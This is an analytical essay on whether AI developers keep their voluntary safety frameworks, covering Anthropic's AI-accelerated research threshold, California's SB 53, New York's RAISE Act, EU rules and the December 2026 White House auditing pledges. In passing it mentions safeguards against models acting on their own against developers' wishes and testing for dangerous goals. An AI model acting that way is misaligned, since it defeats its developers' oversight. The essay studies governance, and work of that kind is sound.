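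METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR thought the public report understated the acceleration, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then. The problem was therefore more a missing warning than a false number, since an acceleration of "less than 2" could mean 1.2 or 1.97, and only 1.97 is a reason to prepare at once.

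Anthropic had narrowed the definition of this threshold on 8 July, a week before the date that METR's review considered. Under the new wording, AI that only keeps progress from slowing down does not meet the threshold. The change is sensible because the clause is about runaway acceleration. But a developer that redefines a limit as it approaches it can hardly expect outsiders to take the change on trust. METR's review helps because its researchers could compare the figures with the definition themselves.

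In its October assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra read the assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

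On 10 November, five days after METR's reviews appeared, Anthropic announced in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions of the relevant paragraph. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened. On 10 November it based its announcement on its overall pace of progress and its expectations for future models, not on the performance of its existing models.

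Anthropic was right to act on expectations, because measurements of progress come after the research that produced it. But forecasts are harder to check than measurements, and Anthropic's forecasts were among the evidence it had redacted from METR's assessment. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors, who can sue over a misleading prospectus, learned of the decision before readers of the safety policy did.

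It is also unclear what the announcement obliges Anthropic to do. Under the policy, the company plans to log and analyse all its critical AI development work, run ambitious security projects and test its models systematically for dangerous goals, but it does not plan a pause. The policy also requires an external review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. On 9 November, the company wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not crossed it. Anthropic could therefore have crossed the threshold as a company even if none of its models has, in which case the review requirement might not yet apply. It told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

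Before February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and dramatic acceleration was one of the thresholds that required them. Meeting that threshold would have had much stronger consequences under that promise. Anthropic dropped the promise less than nine months before it declared the threshold met.

### Frameworks that the law requires

California was the first American state to make this kind of framework a legal duty. SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenues above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and may not retaliate against staff who raise safety concerns. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

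California's law penalizes a developer for breaking its safety framework, but the developer can weaken the framework without penalty if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of an important change. The law therefore does more to enforce these promises than to stop companies from reversing them.

Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53, and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy would therefore probably not count as failing to comply with the framework. But SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could cover some false claims made outside the framework.

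An early dispute under SB 53 showed how much depends on a framework's wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on its own against its developers' wishes. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The group could not sue, because only the attorney general can enforce the framework rules. A developer that writes its own legal duties has a reason to keep them vague, as the White House commitments were.

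New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar to California's law but somewhat stricter. As signed, it takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an office to oversee developers, whereas California left enforcement to lawyers who also have many other companies to watch.

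The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice commit to doing this by writing a framework, sending it to the AI Office and giving the office a report on each such model when they release it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the chapter, but Meta has not.

Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself and fine developers. Its officials can also limit the clauses about rivals in a way that no American law does. They took a strict view of such clauses in July, which suggests they may use this power.

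## Whether opt-outs and labels predict how safety frameworks perform

Regulators have had only a few months to show how strictly they will hold developers to their safety frameworks. Opt-outs and labels have a longer record, and people who distrust self-regulation expect the frameworks to go the same way. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI developers offered opt-outs, crawler tokens and labels in place of laws.
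2. These controls worked poorly where nobody outside the company could check them or force the company to honour them.
3. Developers also offer safety frameworks in place of laws, and outsiders can rarely check or enforce them.
4. Safety frameworks will therefore perform about as poorly.

This is a forecast from similar cases, so it is only as good as the similarity between them.

### Published views on the comparison

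Most published versions of the argument compare advanced AI with social media. Griffin (2023), a policy executive at the browser maker Mozilla, wrote *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI* three weeks after the White House announced its commitments. Griffin felt "eerie deja vu" because companies had offered similar reassurances in the early days of the internet and social media.

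Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* recalls a July 2024 forecast by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht. They argued that safety frameworks would "easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate promises that reduced returns. Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to pause 19 months later. A forecast deserves more weight than an explanation found afterwards, though one success does not prove the reasoning behind it.

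Appel (2024), in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, compared generative AI with social media on 21 features and found that they shared 12, including personalisation and algorithms that outsiders cannot inspect. Appel calls the analogy imperfect but useful. Her paper is about moderating content, so it offers little direct guidance on weapons or runaway agents. Her account of research access is more relevant. Social media companies gave outside researchers access to data, but researchers later struggled to get or keep it. METR's access similarly depends on terms that Anthropic sets.

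*What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (Vykhrest, 2025) draws on experience in TikTok's safety teams. Vykhrest thinks many lessons carry over to AI, but that AI can also do a different kind of harm because the systems themselves decide and act.

On the other side, the Washington think tank ITIF calls the comparison a "false equivalency" in *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?* (2025). It argues that nobody knows whether earlier regulation would have improved social media, since people still disagree about what an improvement would be. That is a good reply to those who say governments should have acted sooner, but it has less force against the four-step argument, which is about whether companies keep their promises.

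Two members of Meta's Oversight Board are more favourable to private rules in *What AI Companies Can Learn from Social Media's Tribulations*, published by Tech Policy Press. They argue that content moderation gradually got better at limiting harm. But they also credit European rules that force platforms to explain their decisions, so their example does not separate the effect of self-regulation from that of law.

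### Promises offered in place of law

Developers offered only some of their controls in place of law. OpenAI cited its unfinished Media Manager to the US Copyright Office, and Google announced a search opt-out while the CMA was preparing an order. In Europe, crawler tokens instead help developers comply with a 2019 directive, and the code on labels helps them comply with the AI Act.

California's AI safety bills provide more direct evidence about safety promises. In 2024 the state's legislature passed SB 1047, the first major American bill aimed at the most advanced models. According to the legal site Lawfare, OpenAI and others argued that self-regulation, or waiting for Congress, would be better, and Governor Newsom vetoed the bill partly because of such claims. SB 53, which he signed a year later, lacks SB 1047's requirement that developers hire outside auditors every year from January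 2026. California therefore got a weaker law, and got it later, as the model of pre-emption predicts.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that the frameworks also informed binding rules in the EU, California and New York. In 2023, GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* left open whether the White House commitments would help or hinder regulation. In California, voluntary safety measures have both contributed to regulation and impeded it.

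A developer's motive only partly helps predict how its safety framework will perform, because a company that volunteers for good reasons can still neglect a promise that nobody checks. Motive mainly affects how long a promise lasts. A promise meant to head off a law will probably lapse when the law becomes unlikely. Anthropic mentioned slow government action when it dropped its promise to pause, which fits that pattern, but a company that sincerely wanted governments to act, and was disappointed, might have done the same.

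### Controls that nobody could check

OpenAI stopped promising that ChatGPT-User would obey robots.txt, and advertisers abandoned Do Not Track, both without penalty. But most websites do not obey Global Privacy Control even though it has legal force. Most platforms improved their labeling between Indicator's two audits, before any law applied to them, so outside checks may have helped.

The claim about unchecked controls also has a gap, because researchers can record only the failures they can see. The known failures therefore all come from controls that somebody could test at least in part, which excludes Google-Extended. It is reasonable to suppose that companies take less care where nobody can catch them, but the record is not enough to establish it.

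### How far outsiders can check a framework

In April 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* described developers as defining safety, judging whether they meet their own standards and interpreting the results, with no institution able to compel them to change, delay or withdraw a release.

That description was soon out of date. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of its public release in June, citing national security. The order showed that a government could stop a release, though it did not enforce Anthropic's framework. The EU's AI Office gained its own powers over developers in August.

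Outside checks may soon become more common too. In September 2026 six companies signed a joint commitment with the White House that included independent audits. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the agreement keeps the United States on a self-regulatory path. Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, but thinks it leaves important questions open.

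*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed in December to hire their auditors by the end of the month. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

*Beyond Training* (2026) explains that when a safeguard depends on a company attesting to something about its systems, the attestation means little unless an independent body verifies it. Companies that only regulate themselves cannot provide that verification, but a consortium with accredited laboratories or auditors might. How much the White House auditors add will depend on what they are allowed to see and publish, as Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment showed.

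### Why frameworks might do better

Opt-outs fail partly because millions of people have to act and many do not know that they can, whereas a safety framework needs only one company to adopt it. Low adoption of opt-outs is therefore irrelevant to frameworks, and only the evidence on enforcement and reversibility applies to them.

Frameworks also have few readers, many of them experts. A former OpenAI employee objected publicly when the company dropped a testing requirement in 2025, whereas a newspaper could easily have missed the change to ChatGPT-User. So far, expert readers have had more influence over what companies disclose than over what they must do. Anthropic revised its risk reports after METR criticised them. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute asked Anthropic to restore its pause commitment, but in November the company reached its threshold for AI-accelerated research without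 planning a pause.

A developer may also be harmed by its own safety failure, while ignoring an illustrator's opt-out usually does it very little harm. This can give it more reason to follow a safety framework than to honor an opt-out, but the incentive is weaker when others bear most of the harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, with most of the losses falling on its competitors.

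Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers would split a $100 billion loss equally after a serious accident, and that carelessness at one of them raises the chance of an accident by 10 percentage points. That carelessness adds 0.10 × 100 = $10 billion to the industry's expected loss, of which the careless developer bears $2 billion. A $5 billion precaution that removed the added risk would be worthwhile for the industry, but the developer would lose $3 billion by paying for it alone. Including harm to the public would widen the gap between the developer's share of the expected loss and the total.

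Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) concluded in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* that industry consortia were key to making aviation and nuclear power safer. These industries may be better comparisons for AI safety frameworks than opt-outs are, because an accident plainly harms the operator. But both industries also had government regulators behind them, which AI developers in the United States mostly lack.

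### Why frameworks might do worse

Keeping a safety promise can cost a developer far more than honouring opt-outs. Obeying every robots.txt refusal deprives it of some training text, but delaying its best model for months could lose it customers and investors to a rival. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites the governance researcher Jonas Schuett, who warned that the high cost of pausing gives developers a strong incentive to comply only superficially.

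Safety promises are also harder for outsiders to verify than opt-outs and labels. Outsiders can check crawlers with server logs and labels with test uploads, but they can't use either to learn how well a company guards a model's weights or what its agents do on internal computers.

Competition is a bigger threat to safety promises as well. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that six companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, indicate in their frameworks that they weigh a model's risk against that of competitors' models. By June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally.

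Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. The institute points out that each proposal depends on rivals in several countries stopping at the same time, on terms everyone can verify. None specifies what would trigger a pause or who would decide. Competition affects opt-outs too, as when Anthropic began training on users' chats by default after its rivals had done so. But a developer can usually be stricter than its competitors about a few websites without losing much.

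### Cheap promises that outsiders can check

Because the differences point in both directions, "about as poorly" is too crude a forecast. The record better supports a narrower one, that developers keep cheap, visible and checkable promises more often than costly or hidden ones. A company gains by keeping a promise if

C < B + q × S

C is what the company gives up by keeping the promise, and B is what it gains from keeping it anyway, including the satisfaction of acting on its own convictions. q is the chance that outsiders discover a breach, and S is what the company would then lose through fines, lawsuits and reduced trust.

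The following figures are invented, with C, B and S in millions of dollars. A promise to obey robots.txt might have C = 2, B = 0, q = 0.9 and S = 10. B + qS is then 9, which is more than C, so the company keeps the promise. If outsiders had only a 5% chance of noticing a breach, B + qS would fall to 0.5 and the company would break it. Delaying a major model might have C = 1,000, B = 200, q = 0.5 and S = 600. B + qS is then 500, so the company releases the model even though a breach has a 50% chance of becoming public.

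The table compares the prediction with crawler tests, Indicator's March 2026 label audit and the average scores that Wang and colleagues gave companies on the eight White House commitments. The ratings of cost and checkability are rough judgements, and anyone making them already knows the results.

| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Can outsiders check it? | Result | Fits the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
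| AI crawlers obey robots.txt | Low | Yes, in server logs | 7 of 9 obeyed | Yes |
| ChatGPT-User obeys robots.txt | Medium: some answers get worse | Yes, in server logs | OpenAI withdrew the promise | Yes |
| Google-Extended keeps pages out of Gemini's training | Low | No | Unknown | Unclear |
| Platforms label AI images and videos | Low to medium | Yes, with test uploads | 14–67% labelled | Partly |
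| White House: mark AI-made media | Low | Mostly | 92% | Yes |
| White House: publish abilities, limits and tests | Low | Yes | 64% | Yes |
| White House: research societal risks | Medium | Hardly; the wording is vague | 55% | Partly |
| White House: share information on risks | Medium | Hardly | 53% | Partly |
| White House: help with society's greatest challenges | Low to medium | Partly | 35% | Unclear |
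| White House: attack models to find dangers | Medium | Hardly | 35% | Yes |
| White House: reward outsiders who report flaws | Low | Yes | 34% | No |
| White House: protect model weights | High | No | 17% | Yes |

The three White House commitments that have low costs and are easy to check (marking media, publishing and rewarding reports) average 63%, compared with 39% for the other five. Much of this gap comes from the inflated score for marking media, without which the first group averages 49%.

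Wang and colleagues' scoring also favours the prediction. They gave credit only for published evidence, so promises that companies carry out in private were bound to score worse. The White House scores are therefore poor evidence that companies neglect those promises. The crawler tests and label audits are better evidence because they measured behaviour, but they cover few promises, and none that was very costly to keep.

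Comparisons within a single commitment are more useful. All 16 companies joined a forum for sharing safety standards, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that counted as sharing information with government. All 16 published what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations. Outsiders can check both kinds of publication equally easily. A description of a model's abilities also advertises it, but a safety evaluation may put customers off, so publishing one can embarrass a company as well as cost it money.

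### Promises that do not fit

Rewards for reporting flaws scored surprisingly low, given that they are cheap and companies gain by advertising them. Wang and colleagues also found the low score surprising. Companies may be reluctant to offer rewards because they invite strangers to find embarrassing problems.

Instagram left most of Indicator's images unlabelled, although anyone could check its labelling. Even California's legal duty does not seem to have made every company provide a public detector. A public failure may do a company little harm if few customers care about it. In the formula, S is then small even though q is high.

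Developers have also kept some demanding promises. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards before it was sure that Claude Opus 4 needed them. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract after refusing a demand for unrestricted use of its model, because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The institute also credits companies with restricting models they thought too dangerous for general release, such as Anthropic's Mythos, which had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers.

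A developer's convictions, or the reputation it gains by acting on them, could explain these decisions. The Pentagon refusal was also public, but outsiders usually cannot see how the armed forces use a model. The institute reports that Anthropic's chief executive, when pressed about a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, said he did not know how the system had been used. He maintained that the use would not have crossed the company's red lines, because a human made the final decision. In this case, it was hard even for the company to check whether the military's use of its model kept to its promise.

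### Limits of the record

About a dozen companies account for most of this evidence, and several appear in many rows of the table. The eight White House scores cover the same 16 companies on the same date, so they are not independent tests. A careless company would do badly on most of them, however demanding each promise was.

Journalists are also more likely to report failures, such as Perplexity's disguised crawler and OpenAI's missing Media Manager, than crawlers that routinely obey robots.txt. Systematic tests such as the study of nine crawlers are less exposed to this bias. Studies of frameworks have a different weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that a company with fewer public promises may have stronger internal controls than one with more.

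Opt-outs and safety frameworks may also have failed for a common reason, such as weak American law or pressure from investors. If so, a bad opt-out record can predict a bad safety record without causing it, but the prediction becomes less reliable once those conditions change. European regulators can now fine developers over frontier safety, and American states have begun to enforce some safety promises, so forecasts based on the record from 2023 to 2025 may be too pessimistic for those places.

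SB 1047 is on the public record because it reached the governor's desk. If a voluntary promise persuades legislators not to draft a bill at all, there is no bill to compare the promise with. The record therefore probably understates how often voluntary promises prevented regulation, and nobody can tell from it whether the laws that were never drafted would have worked better.

The White House pledges of December 2026 offer a chance to test the narrower prediction on promises whose results nobody knows yet. Stan lists what each company has to do:

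| Deadline | Pledge | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor | Likely to be kept: cheap and visible |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan for technical safety controls | Likely to be kept: cheap and visible |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Less certain: cheap, but hard to check |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | Least certain: costlier, and hidden unless the auditor reports on it |
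| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent board committee to review compliance | Less certain: cheap, but only an aim |

If most companies name an auditor on time but publish nothing about their internal standards, that would modestly support the prediction. Detailed audit findings from all six companies would count against it.
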